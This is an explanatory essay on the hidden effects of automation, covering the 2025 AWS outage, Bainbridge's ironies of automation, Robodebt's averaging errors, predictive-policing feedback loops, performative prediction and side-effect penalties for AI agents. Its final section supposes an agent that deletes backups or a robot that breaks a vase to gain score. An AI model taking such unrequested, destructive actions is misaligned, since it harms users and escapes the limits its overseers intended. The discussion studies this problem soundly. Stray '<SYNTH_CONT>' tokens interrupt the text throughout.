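The sequence is much clearer in AWS's summary than it was during the night. w.media's *AWS outage impacts over 80 Amazon apps and services, recovery underway* reports that at 3:35 a.m. the company announced that the DNS problem was "fully mitigated" and that most operations were succeeding. It warned that starting new virtual machines was still a problem. But the load balancers began having trouble two hours after the announcement, and Lambda failed a second time more than three hours after it. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that AWS identified the root cause of "the network issues" at 8:43 a.m., so until then engineers had been looking for the cause of what they now describe as a late stage of the same event.

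Nearly all the evidence about what happened inside the system comes from AWS. AWS promises to publish the scope, contributing factors and remedies after its largest failures, but it chooses what to include, and outsiders cannot inspect the logs. Howard's talk adds much detail about DynamoDB but deliberately leaves out the later stages of the failure, so the explanation of the lease manager's collapse comes from a few paragraphs in the summary.

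External measurements are only a partial check on AWS's account. In *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025), the network-monitoring company ThousandEyesGives two starting times. Its original update, from 20 October, dates the first signs of trouble to 12:55 a.m. Pacific time and says there were no related network problems. Its fuller analysis four days later, which draws on AWS's summary, describes lost network traffic from 11:49 p.m. The end of the outage is also uncertain. ThousandEyes says AWS reported all services back to normal at 3:01 p.m., 41 minutes later than the time in the summary, and *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System* (InfoQ, 2025) says some customers reported problems for up to 15 hours.

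Tracing a failure backwards also leaves out the connections that held. Customers with copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies, although they fell behind. Virtual machines that were already running in Northern Virginia stayed up when their servers lost their leases. An engineer who listed every dependency before the outage would have included these connections along with the ones that failed, and would have had little to indicate which would matter.

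One outage is also too little evidence to estimate how likely the race was. Roman Siewko, a consultant quoted by InfoQ, put availability at 99.84 percent for the year to 25 October 2025. That equals about 14 hours of downtime, roughly the length of this outage. Neither AWS's summary nor Howard's talk gives dates for the code changes that introduced the race, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Enactors had run with it for weeks or years.

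## What automation does to the people who run it

AWS's engineers had little practice in the repairs that its outages of 2017 and October 2025 required, because the systems had rarely needed such repairs before.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why this tends to happen wherever people supervise machines. She wrote mainly about industrial plants but also drew examples from aircraft cockpits. By an irony she meant an outcome directly opposite to what one would expect. Her main example is that the more advanced a control system is, the more it may depend on its operator.

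### How practice disappears

A designer who considers operators unreliable will automate as much of their work as possible. The operators are left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, which Bainbridge called "an arbitrary collection of tasks". They mostly watch the automatic controller and take over when something goes wrong.

The first-order consequence of installing a controller is that a machine does the routine work. The second-order consequence is that operators practise less and become less skilled. The third-order consequence is that when the controller fails, perhaps years later, the operators take over a plant already in trouble and may make the trouble worse.

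Suppose a tank needs to be ten degrees hotter. An experienced operator opens the steam valve by about the right amount, and the temperature rises smoothly to the target. An operator who is out of practice opens it too far, waits to see the effect, then closes it too far, so the temperature swings above and below the target. During these swings, he can't easily tell whether the equipment is faulty or he has misjudged his corrections.

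Operators' knowledge of the plant also fades. People remember best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of staff who had once run them by hand. If so, the loss would show only as those people retired.

Even a skilled operator needs to know the plant's current state to control it. Operators who ran plants manually sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who suddenly has to take over from the automation has no time to do this.

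Automation can quickly deprive operators of practice. Suppose ten operators correct 200 disturbances a year by hand, or 20 each. If a new controller handles 99 percent of them, only two a year are left, and each operator corrects one about every five years. Those two are also likely to be among the hardest, because the controller couldn't handle them. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

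### Watching instead of doing

People are bad at monitoring automated systems. Bainbridge cited vigilance research which found that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She therefore thought an automatic alarm had to do the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log doesn't guarantee attention, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

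The operator may also be unable to judge what the machine is doing. A computer can apply exact rules to more information than a person can follow, and do it faster. If a company uses the computer because human judgement isn't good enough for the task, the operator has no sound basis for choosing which of its decisions to accept.

Rob Karas, an official at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), said his team asked an AI tool to take apart a web application, and the tool found a way to run code remotely (MeriTalk, 2026). Three of his testers, with 60 years of combined experience, could not work out how it had done so.

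Automatic control can also hide a failure by correcting for it until no further correction is possible. *Ironies of Automation*, a 2017 review by Strauch that borrows Bainbridge's title, describes a Boeing 747 that lost power in one engine at 41,000 feet over the Pacific. The plane pulled to one side, and the autopilot steered against the pull with larger and larger corrections. When the autopilot reached its limit, it sounded an alert and disconnected, and the plane entered a spiralling dive. The pilots regained control seconds before the plane would have hit the sea, and they landed in San Francisco.

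Investigators faulted the captain for not monitoring his instruments properly. That criticism is fair but incomplete, because the aircraft he was watching seemed to be flying normally. Bainbridge recommended designing automatic systems that "fail obviously" and draw attention to unusual movements before they become too large to correct.

### Accidents since 1983

Barry Strauch, who spent part of his career at the US National Transportation Safety Board, took part in several of the investigations he reviews. His closest match to Bainbridge's prediction is a cruise ship accident. The captain and his deputy had entered the wrong sea conditions into the automatic navigation system, and the ship began to wander. They raised the steering limit to silence an alarm, which allowed even larger turns, then handed over to the second mate and left the bridge. The second mate switched the system off and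 steered by hand, but his corrections made the swings bigger. The ship leaned to 24 degrees, and 298 of the 4,454 people on board were injured.

The swings look just like those of Bainbridge's unpractised operator, but the second mate's main problem may have been missing information. He didn't know about the settings and had no reason to think they were causing the turns. A better handover might have helped him more than extra hours of manual steering.

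Operators can also misread alarms. When a pipeline burst in Michigan in 2010, alarms reached the control room in Canada almost at once, but for over 17 hours the operators believed that the cause was a gap in the flow, which can form where a pipe rises and falls with the land. They twice ran the pumps to close the supposed gap, which pushed more oil out through the break. The supervisors they called in agreed with them. Bainbridge had warned that a supervisor without recent practice would be no better prepared than the operator. The operators had trained on simulators, but according to the investigators this training had become routine.

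Strauch also found three landing accidents, in 1984, 2009 and 2013, in which pilots left the aircraft's speed to an automatic throttle and did not notice that the speed was wrong. In the first two, the throttle malfunctioned. In the third, at San Francisco, it had stopped controlling speed after the pilots reduced thrust by hand. Neither the pilots nor their instructors knew it could do this, because Boeing had not told its customers. Their airline also discouraged even occasional manual flying, so its pilots had little chance to practise.

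All these cases fit Bainbridge's account, but Strauch chose them to illustrate it, and a collection of accidents leaves out the takeovers that went well. The cases also mix three problems. An operator may have lost skill, stopped paying attention, or never received the information he needed. More practice is a good remedy for lost skill but may do little for the other two.

The experiments that Strauch cites show most clearly how automation affects attention. In one, people noticed system failures better when they were controlling the system by hand than when they were monitoring an automatic controller. In a driving simulator, people in highly automated cars took considerably longer to brake when another vehicle cut in front of them. Drivers were slower whether or not they had experience with the technology. Lost skill is a poor explanation for these delays, since people are unlikely to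 forget how to brake during a simulator session.

### Why accidents can fall while takeovers get harder

Accidents in aviation, chemical refining and nuclear power became less frequent over the same period. Strauch notes that two or three major airline accidents a year were not uncommon in the United States in 1983, but that by 2017 the country had not had a fatal commercial jet accident since the one at San Francisco four years earlier. He credits more reliable equipment and better procedures, oversight and training. Some of the improvement came from automation itself, including systems that warn pilots when they are flying towards a mountain.

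This record is compatible with Bainbridge's argument. In the plant with 200 disturbances a year, suppose practised operators mishandled 1 percent of them, which makes two failures a year. After automation, the operators might mishandle 20 percent of the two disturbances that remain, or

2 × 0.20 = 0.4 failures a year.

Each takeover has become twenty times as likely to fail, but the plant has only a fifth as many failures as before. Partial automation could produce a worse result. If the controller handled only half the disturbances and the operators' failure rate rose to 3 percent, there would be 100 × 0.03 = 3 failures a year. (These figures leave out mistakes by the controller that nobody notices.)

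A company can't conclude from a good safety record that its staff can still take over from the automation. But even if they have lost skill, the company may still be safer with the automation than without it.

### A measurement of lost skill

Accident investigators rarely have a measure of someone's skill from before automation arrived. A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* came closer to providing one. It looked at endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, whose clinics had introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen. When working without AI assistance, the doctors found precancerous growths less often after its introduction than before.

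We would expect this from Bainbridge's argument if doctors who get used to prompts search less well without them. But the study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time. The later patients may have had fewer growths, or the doctors may have had to fit more examinations into a day. Statistical adjustment can account only for differences that the researchers recorded.

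A stronger study would introduce the AI at randomly chosen clinics and measure unaided detection both there and at the clinics without it. If detection fell only where doctors had used the AI, a change in patients or workload would be a much less plausible explanation. The study could also retest the same doctors after several months without AI. A quick recovery would suggest that they had developed a habit of waiting for prompts, which is easier to correct than a loss of skill.

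### Keeping people able to take over

Bainbridge's simplest suggestion was to let operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. Where that is impractical, she recommended simulators. Operators can learn how a process generally behaves from a crude simulator, but they need a realistic one to learn to react quickly and accurately. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she wanted operators to learn general strategies for unfamiliar problems.

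Written procedures also can't cover every event. Bainbridge found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence. *The ironies of ‘human factors’* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) applies her idea of an irony, a solution that makes the problem worse, to training, procedures and design as well as automation.

Bainbridge thought that in some situations a person should not take over at all. A process that can be stopped cheaply and simply should shut itself down. If a failure develops within seconds, only an automatic response is fast enough. If no reliable automatic response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought the process should not be built.

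She didn't think automation always harmed operators. In one study she cites, pilots planned further ahead during aircraft emergencies when they had an autopilot, presumably because it freed them to think.

### Who resolves software incidents

*Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software* (Nash, 2024) examines how automation contributes to software failures and how people respond. Courtney Nash runs the VOID, a public database of companies' own incident reports. She searched more than 10,000 reports for terms such as "automation", "load balancer", "self-heal" and "retry storm", and found 459 matching reports, of which 189 remained after an initial round of coding.

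Coding here means labelling the reports so that a researcher can compare them. Nash used six labels. Four record whether the automation detected the problem, contributed to it, hindered the repair or formed part of the solution. The other two record whether people had to intervene by hand and whether the follow-up tasks included automation. One incident can have several labels. In the 2016 Reddit outage, for instance, the autoscaler shut down healthy servers and then helped by replacing them.

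Nash found that people had to intervene in 75 percent of the incidents that involved automation, or about 142 if the figure refers to all 189 reports. The VOID (2024) adds in its announcement that automation sometimes interfered with access to logs and data, which made the failure harder to understand. The problems in these incidents were typically more complex than those the automation had been designed to handle.

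Nash's sample, like Huang and colleagues' sample of metastable failures, leaves out faults too minor for a company to report, so the 75 percent figure does not mean that automation usually fails. Suppose automation clears 960 of 1,000 faults, the other 40 become public incidents, and people intervene in 30 of those. People would then have intervened in 75 percent of the published incidents but only 3 percent of all the faults. The search terms also affect the sample, since a search for "retry storm" will mostly find cases where automation made matters worse.

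The study supports Bainbridge's claim that people remain necessary, especially for unusual problems, but it did not measure whether engineers had become less able to solve them. To measure this, a researcher would need to compare teams that handle similar failures but differ in how often they practise manual recovery.

### The outages of November 2026

Automation can also give the people who run systems more to do. In November 2026, officials and commentators proposed this as part of the explanation for a series of outages. In their account, AI tools find many more software flaws (first order), so staff have to install fixes faster (second order), and hurried fixes cause outages (third order).

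Six large organisations had failures between 12 and 17 November. The Microsoft outage and the air traffic ground stop came first, followed by trouble at JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency. *‘It’s not fine’* in the Los Angeles Times reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed organisations' efforts to patch and upgrade old systems. Senator Mark Warner linked the failures to AI, which he said was exposing flaws across enormous numbers of systems and putting companies under pressure to fix them all at once.

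Good evidence supports the first link. According to an opinion article in Observer, Microsoft's November security release addressed 1,235 flaws, compared with 63 a year earlier. The article also cites the research firm VulnCheck, which counted over 100,000 flaws published in 2026, more than double the total for 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of the increase to AI.

The second link is plausible, but the work probably hasn't grown twentyfold, because a company often installs many fixes in one update and uses only some of the affected products. The Observer writer, who works with technology executives, describes staff who have to install these fixes while meeting deadlines for older projects and new AI systems. These demands come from different managers, and often nobody checks whether the same people can meet them all.

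Waiting to install a fix is also risky, because attackers may start to exploit a flaw within days of its disclosure. The Los Angeles Times quotes a warning from Google that attackers now use AI to study software updates, identify the flaw each one repairs, and build an attack. Publishing a fix can therefore increase the danger to everyone who hasn't installed it, which adds to the pressure to install it quickly.

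The third link is much weaker. The organisations' own explanations mostly describe something other than a rushed security fix:

| Organisation | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | A defect that had been on its servers since July |
| Federal Aviation Administration | A new router, during a change from copper to fibre |
| JPMorgan Chase | An internal software bug |
| Apple | An unspecified internal update |
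| NSA | Scheduled routine maintenance; a software patch, according to Clayton |

Clayton's explanation is broader than Warner's. The air traffic failure fits "upgrading", but replacing copper lines has no obvious connection with flaws found by AI. Only the NSA's outage has been officially attributed to a patch, and "scheduled routine maintenance" doesn't suggest haste. The Observer writer believes pressure on staff contributed to some of the outages but accepts he cannot say what caused any one of them.

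Some experts thought the number of failures was suspicious. T.J. Marlin, the head of a technology company, called pure coincidence "statistically improbable". How improbable it was depends on how often large outages normally happen. If they occur independently at an average rate of one a week, the chance of six or more in a given week is about 0.06 percent, and the chance of at least one such week in a year is about 3 percent. At an average of two a week, the yearly chance rises to about 58 percent. Journalists may also have reported later failures more prominently because the first two had attracted so much attention.

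The best available evidence on how often hurried fixes break systems comes from Karas, who said on 18 November that his team at CISA had compared a week of network outages with the previous 52 weeks. Outages were "up a little bit", but not significantly. If hurried fixes were breaking systems throughout the economy, we would expect a clearer rise, because small organisations have to install many of the same fixes as large ones.

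But his comparison can't rule out the proposed chain. He appears to have meant the week ending 15 November, which would leave out the failures at JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the NSA. A simple count also gives a brief fault at a small company the same weight as a nationwide ground stop. And if the pressure to install fixes had been growing all year, some of its effects would already be present in the 52 weeks he used as a baseline.

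A better test would compare the share of outages that companies traced to security fixes in 2025 with the share in 2026. Researchers could also check whether outages become more common in the days after a large release of fixes, and whether organisations that install fixes fastest have more outages than those that wait.

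## Effects on the people automated decisions are about

Unlike the staff who run an automated system, the people it makes decisions about may not know it exists until they receive a letter. They may then pay, dispute the decision, change their plans or do nothing, and the system may record that reaction and use it in the next decision.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which wrongly told hundreds of thousands of people that they owed money, worked partly in this way. In theory, programs that direct police patrols do too. The evidence on Robodebt comes from a public inquiry that examined internal emails and officials' testimony, while the usual account of the policing loop comes from mathematical models and simulations.

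### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Income support in Australia depends on what a person earns each fortnight. From 2015 to 2019, the Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid these benefits, used tax records of yearly earnings to look for people who had reported too little income. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains that DHS divided a person's yearly earnings evenly among the fortnights of the year and compared this average with what the person had reported for each one. If the average was higher, DHS inferred that the person had under-reported.

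Suppose that a woman earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, loses her job, and then earns nothing while on benefits for the other 13. Her average is

(13 × A$2,000) / 26 = A$1,000.

She truthfully reported no earnings while on benefits, but the script assigns her A$1,000 of undeclared income in each of those 13 fortnights, or A$13,000 in total. If a hypothetical benefit of A$500 a fortnight fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, an income of A$1,000 would reduce it by A$450. The script would then calculate a debt of 13 × A$450 = A$5,850. DHS could automatically add a 10 percent penalty, bringing the total to A$6,435.

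The woman's yearly income is correct but its timing is wrong. The average also understates her income for the fortnights when she was working, but this doesn't help her because she received no benefits then.

According to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, DHS often averaged income over the employment period the employer had given instead of a full year. That period might not match the time actually worked, so the result could depend on the start and end dates the employer entered. If the woman's employer had entered the correct half-year, the average would have been A$2,000 while she worked and nothing afterwards, and she would have had no debt.

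Uneven incomes were normal among the people the scheme investigated. Professor Whiteford analysed government data and found that almost nobody with earnings had a completely stable income, according to ANU Reporter, an Australian National University publication. Many people also received benefits for only part of a year.

DHS had similar evidence before the scheme began. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) says that in 2014 DHS compared averaged debts with manual calculations and found that just over 95 percent differed. Averaging therefore almost never produced the exact debt. The figure includes small differences and differences in either direction, so it does not mean that 95 percent of people owed nothing.

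Before Robodebt, DHS staff had occasionally averaged income, usually with the person's agreement and with other evidence that the income was regular. Robodebt removed those conditions and applied the same calculation to hundreds of thousands of cases.

### When silence counts as an answer

Before Robodebt, a compliance officer examined the file and could ask employers for information before deciding whether a debt existed. Under Robodebt, DHS asked recipients to explain the difference between the two income figures online. Some had to account for earnings from five years earlier, although nobody had told them at the time that they would need to.

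If a person didn't reply, accepted the tax figure or gave details that didn't explain the difference, the script averaged the income and DHS could demand repayment. People might not reply because they had moved, were ill, had lost their payslips or didn't understand the letter, none of which is evidence of hidden income.

DHS ran a pilot in May and June 2015, first with 1,000 recipients and then with 1,600. About 60 percent did not respond, far more than the scheme's budget had assumed. The Royal Commission concluded that if this happened at full scale, about 60 percent of the planned reviews would produce debts that were probably inaccurate. That would have been roughly 520,000 of the 866,857 possible overpayments covered by the first stage. After the pilot, a briefing was drafted for the head of DHS, but a manager stopped it from going forward.

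DHS later defended the scheme by pointing out that about 80 percent of the first letters it sent in the second half of 2016 had ended in a debt. Critics called the remainder a 20 percent error rate. Neither figure measures accuracy. Suppose 100 people who owe nothing receive letters. If 60 don't reply and another 20 reply but can't find their payslips, the scheme raises 80 false debts, so 80 percent of the letters end in a debt.

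Many people then paid money they did not owe. DHS could deduct repayments from current benefits if a person made no arrangement within 28 days. It could also take a former recipient's tax refund, and software generated the vast majority of the notices for this. Someone who was sure a small debt was wrong might still have found it easier to pay than to spend weeks looking for old bank statements.

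These payments made the scheme appear successful. The Commission found that managers measured success by the number of reviews completed and the amount saved, and that during 2016 they gave the minister very favourable reports on both. The government extended the scheme to more financial years, probably only partly because of the savings. Officials also seem to have assumed that similar differences in other years meant there were similar debts. But a false debt that someone paid counted as a saving, which strengthened the argument for sending more letters.

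Evidence that the debts were wrong had much less effect. Compliance officers complained to their managers. In March 2017 a tribunal decided that averaging did not provide enough evidence of a debt, but DHS neither appealed nor changed its general practice. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that numerous tribunal decisions went against averaging. Each decision could help the person who had appealed, but the script still processed everyone else the same way.

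In early 2017 the minister added a manual step before the script could average anyone's income. This may have caught some mistakes, but the script still averaged incomes, and recipients still had to disprove the result. A whistleblower had said in January that staff were not allowed to check the automated results against evidence people had already supplied.

The automation also failed to reduce the department's work as planned. The online system worked so badly that DHS had to bring in many temporary staff to answer enquiries, and the scheme never achieved the promised savings.

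### Harm and repayment

The false debt was a second-order consequence of averaging, and its effects on people's lives were third-order. The New Daily (2026) reports that some people went into extreme debt or went without food. The Royal Commission recorded that some people with alleged debts died by suicide. By July 2017 the responsible minister knew of at least two deaths in which the family had named the scheme as a factor. The Commission found that neither department involved reviewed the whole scheme in response to these deaths.

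Officials did not intend these harms, but some had anticipated the legal and arithmetical problems. In 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that debts based on averaging might not comply with the law. The proposal that went to a cabinet committee the next year did not explicitly mention averaging and said that the way the government assessed income would not change.

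The National Anti-Corruption Commission investigated six people and found serious corrupt conduct by two. One intentionally misled the Department of Social Services in 2015, and in 2017 the other misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. Better prediction would probably have helped little here, because the people who needed the warning either already had it or would have received it if others had not concealed it.

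The government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of the averaging process did not comply with the law. The government stopped raising debts based solely on averaging that November, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, and in 2020 it decided to reduce all the averaged debts to zero. It refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of just under A$2,000 each.

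The first class action settlement, which a court approved in 2021, was for A$112 million. According to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*, this covered interest and included legal costs. The claimants appealed in September 2024, after the Royal Commission had uncovered new evidence. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, which the agency updated on 21 October 2026, gives the terms of the second settlement:

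| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Debts refunded or cancelled | A$1,751 million |
| First settlement, approved June 2021 | A$112 million |
| Second settlement, approved 23 June 2026 | A$475 million |
| Legal costs of the second settlement | up to A$13.5 million |
| Administration of the second settlement | up to A$60 million |
| Total | about A$2,410 million |

The total agrees with the A$2.4 billion in The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme*. The first row includes the refunds, so roughly A$1 billion of it consists of debts that nobody had yet paid. (TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* says that the scheme "recovered" A$1.76 billion, which appears to confuse the amount it demanded with the amount it collected.)

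Compensation has taken much longer to arrive than the original demands did. Gordon Legal, the law firm administering the second settlement, expects to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027. People who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. One was that people affected by an automated government decision should have a clear way to seek a review, and that agencies should publish the rules their software follows. With a published rule, outsiders could have worked through an example like the woman's above in a few lines of arithmetic.

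### Patrols and crime records

Robodebt used a fixed rule. A program that learns from new data can develop a feedback loop even if nobody conceals anything, because its decisions affect which data it receives.

Place-based crime prediction programs use past crime records to decide where police should patrol. Some of these records come from residents who call the police, and others from officers who discover crimes while on patrol. Officers usually discover more crimes in a district when they patrol it more, even if it has no more crime than other districts. If a program treats those discoveries as a fair measure of crime, it will send more patrols there.

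Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) represent this process with an urn of coloured balls in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. In the simplest version, one officer covers two districts, A and B, and residents report no crimes. Each ball stands for a past crime in one of the districts. Every day the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the district where that crime happened. If she discovers a new crime there, she adds a ball for it.

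Suppose that the two districts have exactly the same amount of crime, and a patrol discovers one on half of its visits to either. The urn starts with six balls for A and four for B because police patrolled A more in the past. Five days might go like this:

| Day | District patrolled | Crime discovered? | Balls for A | Balls for B | Chance of patrolling A next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 6 | 4 | 60% |
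| 1 | A | Yes | 7 | 4 | 64% |
| 2 | A | No | 7 | 4 | 64% |
| 3 | A | Yes | 8 | 4 | 67% |
| 4 | B | Yes | 8 | 5 | 62% |
| 5 | A | Yes | 9 | 5 | 64% |

Another five days could easily favour B. Averaged over many repetitions, A's share stays at 60 percent however long the process continues. The next new ball, for example, leaves the expected share at

0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11 = 0.6.

In each repetition, the share eventually settles at a level that depends on the starting balls and on luck, mostly early on. Nothing moves it towards the correct 50 percent, because a patrol in A provides no information about B. An officer who chose districts by tossing a fair coin would eventually learn that the two districts were equal.

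The model behaves worse if the crime rates differ. Ensign and colleagues give an example in which a patrol has a 10 percent chance of discovering a crime in A and an 11 percent chance in B. By their standard, patrols should match crime, so B should get 11/21 of them, or about 52 percent. But they prove that B's share approaches 100 percent in the long run, because its slightly higher rate brings it more patrols, which then record more crime there.

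"In the long run" can mean an extremely long time. If we ignore chance and start with equal records, B's record grows in proportion to A's raised to the power 1.1. For B's record to become nine times as large as A's, A's must grow by a factor of 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. No city will ever record that many crimes, so the example shows the direction of the drift, but we can learn little from it about the drift's practical size.

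The drift is faster when the rates differ more or the program discards old records. Ensign and colleagues included both features in a simulation based on Oakland, California, where each ball had a 1 percent chance of disappearing each day. They took the starting balls from police drug records and the true rates from estimates of drug use based on public health data. The district with the most records had 609 and a randomly chosen district had 7, so the first had 99 percent of the pair's recorded crime. Based on estimated drug use, its share should have been 61 percent. When the urn was updated only with discovered crimes, the simulation eventually sent all the patrols to the first district.

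### How much the loop matters in practice

Reports from residents weaken the loop because they do not depend directly on where officers go. Ensign and colleagues emphasize that these reports cannot remove it entirely. They may still remove most of it. If reported and discovered crimes have equal weight, their equation gives the first Oakland district about 66 percent of the patrols, when the correct share is 61 percent. When the first district is paired instead with the district that has the second-highest number of records, the equation gives it about 60 percent, when the correct share is 57 percent. Both errors are much smaller than the error of sending every officer to one district.

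This suggests the loop is more dangerous for crimes such as drug possession, which residents may seldom report, than for burglary. But the calculation assumes that residents' reports match the true crime rate in every district. If people in one district distrust the police and rarely call them, their reports will skew the program's results too.

The proposed correction is to ignore some of the discovered crimes. After discovering one, the officer draws a second ball and adds a new ball only if the second draw represents the other district. If p is A's share of the balls, the chances of adding a ball for A and for B are

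p × (crime rate in A) × (1 − p) and (1 − p) × (crime rate in B) × p.

Both expressions contain p × (1 − p), so the new balls arrive in proportion to the crime rates alone. Suppose 90 of 100 patrols go to A and 10 go to B, and half the patrols in each district discover a crime. The police record 45 crimes in A and 5 in B. The correction keeps 10 percent of the records from A and 90 percent of those from B, which leaves an average of 4.5 for each district.

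A police force could apply this correction without changing the prediction software, by filtering the records before the software receives them. Ensign and colleagues tested this on PredPol, a commercial program that Los Angeles and other American cities were using at the time, by simulating a year of patrols 300 times. The predictions varied wildly and did not settle at the right rates until the correction was applied, after which they fluctuated around those rates but were still noisy. Some noise is unsurprising, since the filter in the example above discards 41 of the 50 discovered crimes. Giving each discovery less weight in heavily patrolled districts would achieve a similar correction without discarding any.

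An earlier study, by Kristian Lum and William Isaac in 2016, was also a simulation, although the paper says it had "empirically shown" runaway loops in such systems. It combined real police records with a synthetic population of drug users, and no officers followed its predictions. Both studies therefore provide evidence about what PredPol's method can do with certain data, but they do not measure what happened in a city that used it.

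To observe the loop directly, researchers would need a record of where patrols went, separate counts of discovered and reported crimes, and a measure of crime independent of the police, such as a survey of victims. A police force could also send a small share of its patrols to randomly chosen districts. If, in places where the program usually sent few patrols, they found far more crime than it predicted, that would be good evidence of a loop, and the patrols would also help correct it.

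### When repeated retraining settles down

*Performative Prediction* (2020), by Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt, provided a general theory of "performative" predictions, which influence what they predict. These include Merton's self-defeating predictions and predictions that help to make themselves true.

Imagine a lender that predicts what percentage of its borrowers will default and charges them more interest if it expects more defaults. The higher payments cause some people to default who would otherwise have repaid. Suppose that

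actual default rate = 4 + 0.5 × predicted default rate.

The lender first predicts 4 percent, but 6 percent default. It retrains its model on the new data and predicts 6 percent, and then 7 percent default. The next two default rates are 7.5 and 7.75 percent, and the predictions approach 8. A prediction of 8 percent leads to 8 percent defaulting, so further retraining changes nothing. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable.

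If borrowers react more strongly, retraining may never settle. With a multiplier of 1.2 instead of 0.5, the default rate rises from 8.8 percent to 14.6 and then 21.5, and keeps rising until the lender changes its policy or runs out of borrowers. For this simple lender, retraining settles if the multiplier is less than one, much as the two booksellers' prices depended on the product of their multipliers.

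The general condition is

ε < γ / β.

Here ε measures how far the data can shift when the model changes by a given amount. The other two terms describe the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes, and γ is a minimum for how sharply the loss curves upward around its lowest point. If the condition holds, repeated retraining approaches a single stable model from any starting point. The lender's loss is squared error, for which γ and β are equal, so ε must be less than one.

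The simplest urn model of policing does not meet a condition of this kind. If two districts have equal crime and one gets 90 percent of the patrols, on average 90 percent of the discovered crimes will be in that district. The multiplier is exactly one, so any division of patrols produces crime data that appear to justify it.

A model can also be stable without being good for anyone. At 8 percent, the lender's predictions are perfectly accurate, but the interest it charges because of them causes half of the defaults. An engineer who checked only accuracy would miss this problem. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish the stable model from the one with the lowest error after people have responded, and the two can differ. Even the model with the lowest error may be bad for borrowers, unless the lender includes their losses in what it tries to minimise.

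The theory was an early step, tested on a simulated lender whose applicants changed their details in response to the model. It assumes that people's response depends only on the model now in use. Real borrowers may take years to react, or may remember how an earlier model treated them. A lender also can't learn ε from old data if it has always used the same model. It could instead offer slightly different interest rates to randomly chosen borrowers with the same predicted risk and compare how many default, though some borrowers would pay more than others only because of the experiment.

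## Side effects of AI agents

In the script failures described so far, somebody had written the harmful action before a machine carried it out. The Steam script contained its delete command, and Knight's router still contained Power Peg. An AI agent, a program now usually built on a large language model, instead receives a goal and chooses its own steps. It runs a command, reads the result and picks the next command until it treats the task as finished.

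Suppose the administrator replaces the log script with an agent and tells it to keep the disk below 90 percent full. The script could only delete old logs. The agent could also compress them, move them to another server, delete last year's backups or shut down the program that writes the most. Nobody listed these actions, so a reviewer can't read through them beforehand. The agent may also avoid the script's mistake. If it checks which programs open the log files, it will find the billing job and can keep the files that job uses.

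Testing is harder too, because an agent may take different steps each time it gets the same request. If it deletes the backups in 5 percent of runs, a tester who runs it twenty times has about a 36 percent chance (0.95²⁰) of never seeing the problem.

### What the objective leaves out

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes the problem of side effects mainly for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to choose the actions that maximize a numerical reward defined by the designer. In the paper's example, a robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase stands in its path.

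Suppose a robot earns 1 point for delivering a box and loses 0.01 points for each second it takes. Going straight through a vase in its path takes 10 seconds and scores 0.90, while going around it takes 12 seconds and scores 0.88. The robot therefore breaks the vase to save two seconds. An agent places no value on anything its objective omits, so it will sacrifice any amount of it for a tiny gain in score.

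A designer could penalize a robot for breaking a vase, but the robot might still damage a wall or short-circuit a socket. Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could list every such disruption. They hoped designers could reuse a general penalty across tasks, since a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. They expected side effects to be harmful on average, because the existing state of a place may already reflect what people want.

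The simplest penalty for side effects would apply to any difference from the room's original state. But the robot would then also resist changes that people make, and might stop somebody from moving a chair. Designers can avoid this problem by comparing the room with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing. This creates another problem, because a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box may hurt someone.

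### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed penalising an agent for changing what it is able to achieve. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a set of other goals that it doesn't have to pursue, and deducts points when an action changes how well it could pursue them. Breaking a vase, for example, changes how well the agent could pursue any goal that involves the vase, and one of those may be the goal the designer should have specified.

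Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, define the adjusted reward for taking action a in situation s as

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ / n) × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

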